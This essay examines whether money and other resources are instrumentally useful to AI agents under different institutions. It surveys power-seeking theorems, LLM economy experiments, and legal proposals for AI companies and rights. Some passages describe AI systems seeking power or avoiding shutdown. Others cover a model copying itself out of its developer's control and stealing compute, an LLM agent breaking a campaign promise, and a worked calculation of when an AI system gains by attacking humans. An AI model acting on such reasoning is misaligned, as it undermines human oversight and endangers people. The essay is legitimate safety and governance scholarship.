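Physical resources also depend on technology. A battery is useless to an agent with nothing to run on it, so energy, too, is convergent only within a class of settings. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat technology itself as a resource because it lets an agent turn some resources into others. An agent can take tools and knowledge to an empty planet, but not the shops that make money useful. This difference is limited, however, because advanced technology usually needs many suppliers. If a computer breaks there and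 needs a new processor, its owner may be unable to make one.

These last two replies show that the argument's conclusion is true of energy as well as money. That does not make the two equally convergent, because energy can be useful with or without other agents, while money can be useful only among them.

### What the theorems assume about the environment

Researchers have tried to prove versions of the convergence thesis mathematically. Their theorems apply to idealised agents that always choose the best plan for their goals. To state these theorems, the researchers have to specify what each resource lets an agent do, and for money and status that depends on institutions.

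Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide a universe into regions. At each step, an agent assigns some of its resources to each region, and these determine what it can do there. Its actions may use up resources or produce more. It values only the final state of each region, and adds these values together.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent doesn't care what happens in a region but could gather resources there without any lasting loss, at least one of its best plans includes gathering some. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan includes gathering some. This holds even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

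In their example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in a region it doesn't care about. It does this because energy gathered in one region can be used in any other. If the units worked only in some regions, as a local currency does, an agent that cared about none of those regions would have no reason to collect them.

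In the model, a resource is anything that lets an agent do more, so money can be one. A coin counts if holding it lets the agent buy bread. But the modeller has to decide whether it does, so the theorem cannot show that coins are useful in a given setting. The model also assumes that extra resources never do harm. That assumption fails in the simple search model when nobody accepts money, because holding it is then a handicap.

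Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power in nearly the same way as general usefulness in a setting. They describe an environment as a map of states and the moves between them, and a goal as a reward attached to each state. The power of a state s is

[(1 − γ)/γ] × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the total reward from the best plan that starts at s, R(s) is the reward for already being at s, and γ is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent is very patient.

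The formula becomes simple for a very patient agent that can choose one of n final states and stay there. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, power is n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one final state and 2/3 for two. Suppose a woman in a shop has a coin that will buy any one of nine goods. She has ten final states, including keeping the coin, so her power is 10/11, or 0.91. Without the coin she has one final state, and her power is 0.50. The coin therefore adds 0.41 to her power in the shop. On an island without sellers it adds nothing, because she has one final state with or without it.

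Turner and colleagues prove that an agent tends to keep its options open in environments with certain symmetries. Roughly, if the options after going right include a copy of all the options after going left, then going right is best for at least as many goals as going left. They count goals by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of reassigning them to the states. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have such symmetries. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

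They also show that seeking power can be a detour. In one example, going north gives the agent a choice of three final states and a power of 3/4, while going north-east gives it only two of those states and a power of 2/3. But north-east is the better move for two-thirds of goals, since north is better only when the agent most wants the third state. Earning money can be a detour in the same way. Someone with flour and an oven who wants a loaf should bake it, even if taking a job would let her buy a hundred other things.

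Turner (turntrout) warns in *lower stakes alignment scenario* that Bostrom's thesis should be applied carefully, because the danger from power-seeking depends on the structure of the agent's environment as well as on the agent.

How a modeller divides the world into states also matters. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single state of being shut down with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can move around inside but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. One could object that the states in Dreamland are so alike that an agent would value them about equally, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

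The same difficulty arises in measuring purchasing range. The formula above assigns a power of 0.98 to a coin that buys any of fifty brands of soap, but only 0.80 to one that buys soap, bread or medicine, though almost anyone would prefer the second coin. Purchasing range therefore has to be measured as a share of the things an agent might want, and somebody has to decide which differences between goods matter.

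### Having a resource and going after it

Even if a resource would help with almost every goal, an agent may have good reason not to pursue it. Gallow would find a billion pounds useful but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot has no such values to restrain it. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know what else it values and what it would have to give up to get the resource.

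Gallow considers a rational agent whose desires we know nothing about. We would have no reason to think that it preferred one outcome to another, and learning how much it liked one outcome would not help us predict how much it liked the others. In a single decision between two acts, it would be equally likely to prefer either.

Gallow finds that in more complicated decisions, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and make choices that leave it more options later. For example, if it can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and is equally likely to favour any of the ten, it will take today's prize only one time in ten. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

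These biases can favour opposite choices when the resource is money. Someone who saves money instead of buying firewood has more choices later, which counts in favour of saving. But prices may rise or sellers may refuse the money, so saving also leaves more to chance. Which bias is stronger depends on the setting.

A common objection is that the decisions in Gallow's argument include nothing like gathering resources or improving technology, which make later actions more effective. Two complete plans may be equally likely to suit an unknown goal, even though most of the best plans start by getting the same tool.

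For example, a robot at the start of a 100-metre road might have ten moves to get as close as possible to a particular metre mark. On foot, it can advance one metre or stand still in each move. It could instead spend the first move fetching a bicycle, then advance ten metres or stand still in each remaining move. The bicycle gets it closer than walking to 85 of the 100 marks, even though it has only 10 possible finishing points by bicycle and 11 on foot.

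The bicycle helps because finishing near the right mark is nearly as good as finishing on it. Gallow's assumptions rule this out, since under them we couldn't infer how much the robot likes one mark from how much it likes the next. Real goals are usually more like the robot's, so the objection is a good one and restores some of the case for convergence on useful tools. But whether money is such a tool still depends on the setting. A bus ticket in place of the bicycle would help with those 85 goals only if there was a bus and the driver accepted the ticket.

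Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. One answer is that the action raises the chance of success, but we then have to say compared with what. In his example, an academic has a 95 per cent chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes now and then, and almost none if he never publishes. Publishing now and then raises his chances compared with never publishing but lowers them compared with publishing regularly. Sharadin therefore favours the view that doing A rather than B promotes a goal if success is more likely with A than with B.

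On this view, almost any agent has reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources rather than none, but it will rarely face only those two options. It may have no reason to acquire an extreme amount rather than a moderate one. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. By contrast, more computing power would always help an agent calculate the digits of pi. Even then, Sharadin argues, trying to get an extreme amount may be harder and riskier than trying to get a moderate one.

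He also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Having a dollar doesn't make the world more like one in which the person has bought gum, so on this view earning the dollar would not promote buying gum. That is hard to accept, since most means work by making a later step possible. Supporters of the view usually also appeal to probability, which brings back the question of what to compare.

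Institutions can change what an agent should do even when its goals stay the same. Suppose that earning one more unit of money takes a day, and that spending the day working directly on a goal would raise the chance of success by 0.30 on average. The agent should usually earn the money in the market society, where the unit is worth 0.84, and work on the goal in the rationed society, where the unit is worth 0.22.

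## Experiments with artificial agents

When Russia freed its prices in 1992, so much else changed at the same time that nobody can say exactly how the reform affected the usefulness of the rouble. In a simulated economy, researchers can change one rule and rerun the simulation with the same agents. They have done this since the late 1980s, with agents ranging from short lists of rules to large language models.

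### Programs that learned to trade

Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990) replaced the traders in Kiyotaki and Wright's first model, with its light, medium and heavy goods, with learning programs. Each program had one list of if-then rules for trading and another for consuming, and every rule had a score. When several rules fitted a situation, the program used the one with the highest score. That rule's score then moved towards the average of what it had earned, and a rule that led to consumption passed some credit back to the trading rule that had made it possible. The programs started with no information about which good they would benefit from consuming or about storage costs.

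The programs came to use the light good as a medium of exchange. When Marimon and colleagues raised the reward for consumption from 100 to 500, theory predicted that patient traders would also use the heavy good this way. The programs expected to do so were willing to accept the heavy good, but then consumed it for no benefit instead of trading it on. Ochs and Duffy's human players also had trouble with this trade, but they mostly refused to accept the heavy good.

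In another version, 48 traders started with a worthless object that nobody could consume, and the programs learned to accept it. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a lecture with code for rerunning the experiments, reproduces this result. After 1,250 rounds of the lecture's run, each type of trader was holding the object 22 to 37 per cent of the time.

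The object cost nothing to store, while the three goods cost 9, 14 and 29 points a round, so, like Duffy and Ochs's tokens, it was attractive even to a trader that never considered who would take it next. Marimon and colleagues mention in a footnote that the economy did not settle down when the light good cost only 0.1 to store, probably because that good was then almost as convenient as money. Coordination was also easier than it would be among independent traders, because all the traders of one type shared one list of rules. When a rule worked well for one of them, the rest could use it immediately.

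These programs could swap goods but not owe each other anything. In *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money*, Ferraciolli and Araújo (2025) criticize most formal models of money for starting with exchange alone and so leaving out Ingham's view of money as a measure of debt.

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) studied the simpler problem of whether agents could discover barter. Their agents learned by trial and error to earn reward in a virtual landscape of apple and banana trees. Apple farmers were good at picking apples but preferred to eat bananas, and banana farmers were the reverse. An agent could post an offer, such as one apple for one banana. If a neighbour posted a compatible offer, the software swapped the fruit in a single step, so neither could take the other's fruit and leave. Under this rule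 the agents learned to trade, and some later became merchants who acquired a fruit where it traded for less of the other fruit and exchanged it where it traded for more.

Johanson and colleagues then replaced the offers with simpler actions. Agents could drop fruit on the ground or give it to the nearest agent, and hope to get something back. They almost immediately stopped doing either. The agents had lost both their protection against theft and a ready-made way to trade, so the result doesn't by itself show that trade needs such protection. To discover barter, two agents would have had to hold back from eating their fruit at the same time and place, which rarely happens by chance. Johanson and colleagues believe that groups of human players would have managed it.

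Trade also depended on a hunger penalty. In the standard version, an agent lost reward if it went more than 30 steps without eating. When the researchers removed this penalty, trade disappeared. Agents trained with the penalty had learned to carry spare fruit, which they could then offer to others. Without it, they ate what they picked and had nothing to trade. Agents with an older learning algorithm never learned to trade, even with the penalty and the automatic swaps. An agent that would gain from a market can therefore get nothing from it because it never learns how to use it.

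### Conventions among language models

Language models start with far more knowledge, since people often write about shops, debts and elections. But a currency also requires many agents to settle on the same object. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models can reach a similar agreement without a leader. They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked each to pick one of ten letters. Both agents gained points if they picked the same letter and lost points if they did not. Agents could see their own last five rounds, but nobody told them that they belonged to a larger group.

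With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using a single letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In one test with two letters, agents whose first choice had matched their partner's repeated it 99.4 per cent of the time, and those whose first choice had not matched switched 97.3 per cent of the time.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. After mixed results, the agents treated the letters differently. Following one such history, they chose M 85 per cent of the time, but with M and Q swapped throughout that history, they chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. If language models settled on a currency among themselves, a similar bias could determine which one they chose, regardless of its merits.

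Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter from the rest. Once there were enough of them, everyone switched to that letter. In the search model, officials who always accept a currency can similarly lead private sellers to accept it. But agreeing on a letter is easier than agreeing on money, because agents give up nothing by choosing a letter and both are rewarded as soon as they match. A seller who accepts a token gives up something now and gains only if a later seller takes it.

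### Six agents and three tasks a day

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran the most detailed test so far of how language models treat resources under different rules. They built small worlds of six agents, all running on GPT models or all on DeepSeek models. The agents could send messages, vote, stand for office, and transfer energy to one another. Nobody told them to cooperate, keep promises or compete.

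Energy was a number that the software tracked for each agent. An agent started with 38 units, used 3 a day and 0.08 for every call to its model, and was permanently out when its energy reached zero. It could gain 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle, but there were only three puzzles a day and an agent needed an assignment to work on one. Each world lasted up to 25 days.

In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents gained 944 units of energy by solving 62 puzzles. They started with a total of 2,736 units, so they lived mostly on their initial supply, and they survived about 11 days on average. They made 86 transfers, averaging 1.6 units each. Of these, 34 went to agents that would otherwise have lacked the energy to cover the next day's charge, and 30 of those agents survived that day.

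Zhang and Shang also ran one world without puzzles, where an elected leader chose supplies from a public stock. The agents exchanged 83 messages but made no transfers. Zhang and Shang conclude that, without productive work, balances, elections and the ability to transfer energy are not enough to produce exchange. The evidence for this is thin. Two of the 12 worlds with puzzles also had no transfers, so the result in this one world could easily be chance. The six agents also had little reason to ask for energy. They still had some left when they dropped out, which happened because they had used up a separate allowance of model calls, and more energy would not have prevented it.

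### A real office and an empty title

The main experiment compared two kinds of office. In six worlds, the winner of the election decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the agents campaigned and voted in the same way, but the software handed out the puzzles at random and the winner had only a title.

Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises towards 1 as shares become more unequal. They averaged the coefficients for puzzles assigned so far and current energy. The real office raised this average by 0.085 compared with the empty title. The increase was 0.122 with GPT and 0.047 with DeepSeek.

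To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, they considered every way of relabelling each model family's six worlds as three with a real office and three with an empty title. Of the 400 ways, 10 give a gap at least as large as the one observed, so p = 0.025, which is exactly the limit they had set for a positive result.

Nearly all of the increase in inequality was in energy, where the coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with only 0.020 for puzzles. Agents that had dropped out counted as having no energy, so the measure partly reflects which agents were still active. Officeholders with real power often gave work to themselves, especially in the GPT worlds. But the office also reduced the number of days on which nobody received work by about 2.7, and the longest time any agent went without an assignment by 1.5 days.

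Candidates for the real office made ten specific promises of puzzles to other agents and kept four. In three cases, an agent voted for a candidate on condition that it would get a puzzle, and then got one. In another case, a candidate offered an agent a puzzle in return for support, won, and gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted breaking its promise. Candidates for the empty title made no such promises, apparently because they understood that the titleholder had no puzzles to give.

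Rank can also fail when it conflicts with ability. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on when such hierarchies form, reports that the weaker of two models gave way in 78 per cent of trials, whichever had been given the higher status. When the weaker model had the higher status, the two gave way to each other about equally often, around 75 per cent of the time. The thesis treats this as a complete failure of the assigned rank. Voigt's uniform worked better on the soldiers in Berlin, who could not easily check whether he was a captain, whereas two models working on the same problem can compare answers.

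### When energy becomes a number

In four more worlds, agents could still see their energy balances and transfer energy, but running out had no effect. All 24 agents lasted the full 25 days. The table compares these worlds with four matched ones in which agents needed energy to continue. The elected leader assigned the puzzles in both sets of worlds.

| Total over four worlds | Energy needed | Energy only a number | Where the change occurred |
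|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 41 | 1 | 39 of the 40 lost were in GPT worlds |
| Transfers that kept an agent going | 12 | 0 | GPT worlds |
| Loans repaid within a day | 12 | 0 | GPT worlds |
| Promises of puzzles | 9 | 36 | DeepSeek worlds |
| Votes exchanged for puzzles | 2 | 5 | DeepSeek worlds |

Transfers fell substantially, even though the agents had more time to make them. This fits the claim that a resource loses its usefulness when the rule behind it disappears. But nearly all of the fall comes from two GPT worlds, because the DeepSeek agents made hardly any transfers in either version.

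The agents kept competing for office, with 89 contested elections in the four worlds. Zhang and Shang describe this as a shift from helping others continue to controlling scarce work. The pattern in the table seems less consistent, since the GPT agents stopped making transfers while the DeepSeek agents made more promises. Some of the extra promises must have come from the agents living longer, which gave them more elections to make promises in.

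It is odd that the models still competed for the work, because the puzzles now earned them only a higher number. They may have treated solving puzzles, or having a high balance, as a goal in itself. They may also have been copying how people behave in elections. Neither reason for competing would depend on what the office could get them, and the same is true of the human taste for rank that Postlewaite discusses.

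Useless energy could also have become fiat money. It was scarce and easy to transfer, and the agents could have used it to buy votes and puzzles. They could have begun to accept it because they expected others to, as Camera and Casari's players did with tokens, but they made only one transfer in all four worlds. Six agents who knew one another may not have needed money, and the experiment did not include a larger group of strangers.

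Zhang and Shang also changed the wording of the instructions without changing the rules. Agents still helped others to continue in four worlds where the sentence telling them to survive was removed. In four others, political terms were replaced with neutral symbols, and agents still competed for the office. Changing what energy did affected transfers much more than either change of wording.

Each of these three comparisons has only four worlds on each side, and the agents' only work was solving cybersecurity puzzles. The agents may have worked out for themselves when a loan or a bargain over votes would help them, but they did not have to invent these practices, which are common in their training text. The results are therefore better evidence of how models with human habits respond to a change of rules than of what any possible agent would do.

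### Asking models which money they prefer

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, released in March 2026, is a much larger study that asked 36 models about money directly and reports 9,072 answers. The models chose Bitcoin in 48.3 per cent of the answers, stablecoins in 33.2 per cent, and ordinary currency or bank money in 8.9 per cent. Their choices depended on what the money was for.

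| Use | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Currency or bank money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Stating prices | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% |
| Final settlement | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% |
| Everyday payments | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% |

The models had no money. They wrote what they would choose in an imagined situation, where no seller could refuse their payment and they would lose nothing if the price of bitcoin fell. The study therefore measures stated choices, which depend heavily on the wording of the question.

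According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology*, every model first read that it was an independent agent with no loyalty to any currency or institution, and that it should judge money by properties such as speed, cost, volatility, censorship resistance and counterparty risk (the risk that someone who owes the money will fail to pay). Volatility counts against bitcoin, while censorship resistance and low counterparty risk are among its main selling points. The list leaves out acceptability and legal protection, two of the main advantages of ordinary money.

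Some of the seven questions about saving went further. In one, the savings had to depend as little as possible on any single institution. In another, they had to last 10 to 20 years without relying on one, and in a third they had to be "not tied to any single country's monetary policy or banking system". A pound in a bank account fails the third condition by definition and does badly on the other two.

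This wording cannot explain the whole result. The three questions account for 972 of the 2,268 answers about saving, or 324 each. Even if all 972 were bitcoin, the models would still have chosen it in 822 of the other 1,296, or 63 per cent. Gold would also meet the three conditions, but the category that included it received only 4.2 per cent of the answers about saving. The models seem to favour bitcoin as a way to save, at least when given those opening instructions.

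The number of answers makes the study look more precise than it is. Each model answered the same 28 questions nine times, with small changes to the settings that control randomness, but the changes made almost no difference. The results depended far more on which models were tested. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models*, Anthropic's models chose bitcoin 68.0 per cent of the time on average, and OpenAI's 25.9 per cent. Anthropic made 12 of the 36 models. If each of the six developers counted equally, the overall figure for bitcoin would fall from 48.3 to 43.8 per cent.

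Answers also changed sharply between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose bitcoin 88.5 per cent of the time and never chose ordinary money, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, chose bitcoin 52 per cent of the time and ordinary money 27 per cent. The institute states in its summary that smarter models prefer bitcoin more, but it reports on its own page about the models that the highest-scoring one in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred stablecoins. If the answers came from reasoning about what an agent needs, capable models from different developers should agree more than they do. Training probably explains much of the difference.

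The Bitcoin Policy Institute advocates for bitcoin, and one of the study's authors used to direct policy and advocacy at BTC Inc, a bitcoin company. The institute's *Future of Money* concludes that demand for bitcoin payment systems is likely to grow. It also presents the results as a rejection of state money, although 42 per cent of the answers were for ordinary money or stablecoins, most of which are promises of dollars. The institute did publish its prompts, and it acknowledges that their framing may have influenced the results. It also acknowledges that the answers reflect patterns in training data and do not predict what people or agents will adopt.

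Some of the models' reasons were sensible for the situation described to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly noted that it had no legal personhood, and argued that a bank might therefore freeze or seize its money, while it could hold the key to its own bitcoin. The strength of that argument depends on institutions, specifically on what the law and the banks allow such an agent to do.

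## What an AI agent could use under different institutions

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's statement about its legal position was correct. American law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains, so a model cannot own property or make a contract in its own name. But the model could not have a bank account to freeze, because banks must know who their customers are, and a model has neither a passport nor a company registration.

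### Persons, companies and wallets

Legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws. These laws change little for now because AI systems already had no rights, but they prevent judges from granting any. According to the Missouri House's summary, a Missouri bill would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts, and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

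A company is a legal person no matter who makes its decisions, so an AI system might be able to act through one. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but the rules for other kinds of company are often looser. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) cites a 2023 article in *Science* arguing that several states' laws do not clearly stop an AI system from running a company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) adds that Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by an algorithm. Tennessee might therefore recognise an organisation run by an AI system, even though it refuses to treat the system itself as a person.

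Delaware may go further. In July 2026 its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who heads the company Norm Ai, proposed a legal form called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would run the company's daily affairs, and at the agent's direction the company could own and sell property, take on obligations, sue and be sued. Each AIC would have one human or corporate member and operate under supervision in a trial scheme. In October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In mid-November, Quinn (2026) still described it as a proposed law in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

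An agent that pays for something usually spends somebody else's money. In April 2025, Mastercard and Visa both announced schemes in which a cardholder gives an agent a token that replaces the card number and works only within limits the cardholder sets. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which followed that September, adds a signed record of what the user authorised. In each case, a person or company owes the money. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Virtual Agent Economies* that the designers of today's payment systems had only people and companies in mind.

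Card payments also work poorly for very small purchases. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, describes an agent paying a tenth of a cent for one answer from another model. A card processor's fixed fee of 30 cents would be 300 times the price. Xu argues that agents should pay through blockchains instead, since some charge only a fraction of a cent. Coinbase's x402 system, from 2025, lets a website charge a program in stablecoins.

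A crypto wallet doesn't require proof of identity, so any program that can generate a private key can receive and spend coins. But controlling coins is different from owning them. If a thief copies an AI agent's key, the agent cannot sue, and a court would probably treat the coins as belonging to whoever deployed the agent. The Missouri bill would deny AI systems the status of controller as well as owner, but this would not take away the agent's key.

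### One agent in five settings

Suppose an agent's task is to translate ten thousand out-of-print books. It needs computing time, permission to read a library's scans, and a scanner for the books not yet scanned. The table gives a rough judgement of how much the agent would benefit from having more of each resource. Computing access here means time on somebody else's processors, while processors the agent controls directly count as physical resources.

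| Setting | Money | Reputation | Credentials | Computing access | Physical resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending for a principal | High, within the budget | Low, since the principal gets most of the credit | High, until the principal cancels them | High, while the principal pays | Moderate, since the principal owns them |
| Wallet, no legal standing | Moderate, since many sellers refuse | High, since courts won't help | Moderate, since many issuers refuse | High, but harder to buy | Moderate, since it has no title |
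| Legal standing | High | High | High | High | High |
| Economy of agents with shared records | Moderate, mostly for dealing with outsiders | Very high | Very high | High, and partly earned by reputation | Moderate, since outsiders supply most of them |
| No rivals | None | None | None, except passwords for machines | None, since nobody rents it out | Very high |

An AI agent can use the card and library pass of the person or company that gave it a task, but it can't keep unspent money for its next project. If it translates a document well, customers are likely to remember the model's developer or the firm that sold the translation, since they may never deal with the same copy of the agent again. A bigger budget helps the agent do its task, but would help it pursue a goal of its own only if it misused the money.

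With a wallet and no legal standing, the agent could save its earnings for any purpose, but it could buy fewer things. A computing company might reasonably prefer a customer it can sue. The agent would also be at risk, because the company could take the payment and supply nothing. Xu proposes smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold a payment until a condition is met. These work well when a program can check the result, as with a calculation that comes with a proof, but badly for translating a novel, because no simple check can settle whether the translation is good.

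The agent therefore needs a good reputation. Xu suggests that agents could use their reputation as collateral for a loan and lose it if they failed to repay. But an agent with a bad record can generate a new key in moments and start again with no record, so the collateral is worth only the money and effort the agent would need to build a new reputation.

Legal standing would let the agent sign a year's lease on processors, borrow against its income and recover its scanner from a landlord who kept it. It would also let creditors seize the agent's assets. Money would be most useful in this setting. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals, so a more capable agent could buy more with the same budget.

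In an economy of agents with reliable shared records, the translator could give its work away and later receive computing time from others who could see what it had done. Kocherlakota's theorem implies that such agents could do without fiat money among themselves. They might still use it, since laboratory groups with tokens cooperated more than groups with records. They would also need ordinary money to pay outsiders, such as an electricity company that charges in dollars.

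An agent with nobody else around could not buy or rent anything, or impress anyone. A licence to use the scans would be useless, but the password to the library's computer would still work, because a machine checks it. The agent would have to run on hardware it controlled and make its own spare parts. It would still need processors and electricity, as any AI agent does, but a cloud account would be as useless as money, because it is a contract and nobody would be there to honour it.

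### Registration and records

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that markets depend on legal identity, which people tend to take for granted. In ancient Athens, a man had to register as a citizen before he could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Companies today must register with a state to sue and be sued in its courts. AI agents have no equivalent, and the paper describes two ways to provide one.

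The simpler way is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for whatever it does. But courts seldom hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. If someone tells an agent to make $1 million, and it commits a fraud that nobody anticipated to do so, existing rules may not make the user pay. Hadfield and Koh expect that legislators would need to write new rules, which would affect how developers build agents.

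A legal system could let AI agents sue and be sued in their own names, as companies do. An agent would then need assets that a court could seize. Money would be more useful to the agent because the law would protect its right to hold and spend it, but courts could also punish the agent more easily.

Either system would need rules about records. A permanent blacklist would discourage cheating, but it might also exclude an agent because of an accident. Long records can lead everyone to deal with the same few established agents, so newcomers get no chance to build a record. Agents may also learn to erase or falsify their histories. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents should be allowed to sell their records, which would make it possible to buy a reputation.

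Tomašev and colleagues propose making reputation portable through verifiable credentials, which are statements that an issuer signs with a private key. A marketplace could certify that an agent had completed 500 orders, and a buyer elsewhere could check the signature but would still have to trust the marketplace. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules, and might make it illegal to deal with unregistered ones. An expelled agent could keep all its coins, but most sellers might no longer accept them.

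They also suggest that agents could have their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, partly to stop a crash among agents from spreading. In the "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading contributed, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in roughly 15 minutes. The controls would also determine how generally useful the currency was. If agents could spend it on computing time but not on land or shares, hoarding it would help them with far fewer goals.

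Such a currency could also divide computing time among people whose assistants differ in ability. Tomašev and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, imagine giving every user the same amount and letting their assistants bid. If two assistants were bidding for the same hotel room, one could withdraw in return for a payment and spend it on something its user cared about more. A better assistant might still bid more cleverly. Since software can create any number of fake users, each person would also need to prove they were a unique human before receiving a share.

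### Companies that agents run

Arbel and colleagues propose a company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like the Delaware AIC, it could own property, make contracts and go to court. People would own it, and a public register would list them. The owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could give its subordinates limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if it was validly authorized under the certificate.

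The proposal starts from the idea that agents with very different goals need money, energy and computing power. Arbel and colleagues see this as a way to influence agents, though writers on instrumental convergence usually treat it as a danger. If an A-corp caused harm, a court could take some of its assets, leaving its managers less to spend on their goals. The managers would therefore have a reason to take care even if they did not value obeying the law. The argument requires only that agents act in ways that serve their goals, not that they feel fear or greed.

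The A-corp also gives agents a reason to be careful about whom they trust. If a manager shared its certificate with an agent that had different goals, that agent could spend the company's money on those goals, and the manager would have no legal claim against it. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps whose managers make this mistake to run out of money, and those whose managers share a goal to survive.

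They apply the same reasoning to a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. The copy would be "effectively unbanked", because computing companies would prefer customers with enforceable contracts. Arbel and colleagues want the law to reinforce this preference by requiring businesses to check that any agent they deal with belongs to a registered A-corp. This would make it harder for an escaped copy to buy computing time, but wouldn't stop it from stealing computing time by breaking into a data centre.

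An A-corp has legal standing, but the agent that manages it does not. The company's owners could take all the profits and close it down, and the agent's saving would then have done nothing for its own goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let successful managers spend part of the company's assets as they wished, as a kind of salary. How much the threat of losing assets influences a manager would then depend partly on how generous the owners were.

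Owners may also use these companies to avoid liability. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises Claudio Zucca's argument that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread a business over many of them. Suppose someone runs 100 agents, any of which could cause $1 million of damage. The victim of an accident can recover up to $100,000 if one company with that much money runs all the agents, but only $1,000 if each agent has its own company with $1,000. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this, and that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital. Zucca doubts that capital requirements for each company would work when companies are so cheap to create. If Zucca is right, victims' compensation would depend largely on how readily courts made owners pay.

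### Trade as a reason for peace

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three people behind the A-corp proposal, earlier made a broader case for giving AI systems legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours and are capable enough to threaten us. Each side would be safer if it disabled the other first, even though both would lose by fighting. A law against cruelty to AI systems would do little to change this. They argue that rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages would do more, because they would allow many small trades that benefit both sides and would end if either attacked.

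An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose trade earns an AI system 10 units a year for as long as peace lasts, and it values each year at 0.9 of the one before. Peace is then worth

10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.

If a successful attack would be worth 300 and a failed one nothing, the system should attack only if its chance of success is above one in three. If it has no right to keep its earnings and gets only 2 units a year from peace, peace is worth 20, and attacking is the better choice at any chance above about 7 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance of success, the system would therefore keep the peace only if it had property rights.

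The rights have this effect only if the system believes that people will respect them. A promise of property that a government could cancel next year would add little to the value of peace. People would also need a reason not to attack first, and the system could give them one by supplying things they value.

### Rights that bring power

The same rights could make an attack more likely to succeed. If the system in the example spent its profits on data centres and robots, and these raised its chance of winning from 10 to 40 per cent, it would do better to attack. Trade would then have delayed the conflict but also funded it. But if the system's yearly earnings from trade had also doubled, peace would be worth 200, and it would need a chance of winning above two in three for an attack to be worthwhile. The effect of the rights therefore depends on whether the system's power grows faster than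 the benefits it gets from peace.

AI Frontiers acknowledges that a capable AI system could use property, contracts or control of companies to gather wealth and political power at everyone else's expense, but adds that a sufficiently powerful system might do this without any legal status. Political rights are especially risky because a company could copy AI systems to create many digital voters. AI Frontiers therefore favours narrow prohibitions, such as bans on voting or access to bank accounts, over a ban on every kind of legal status.

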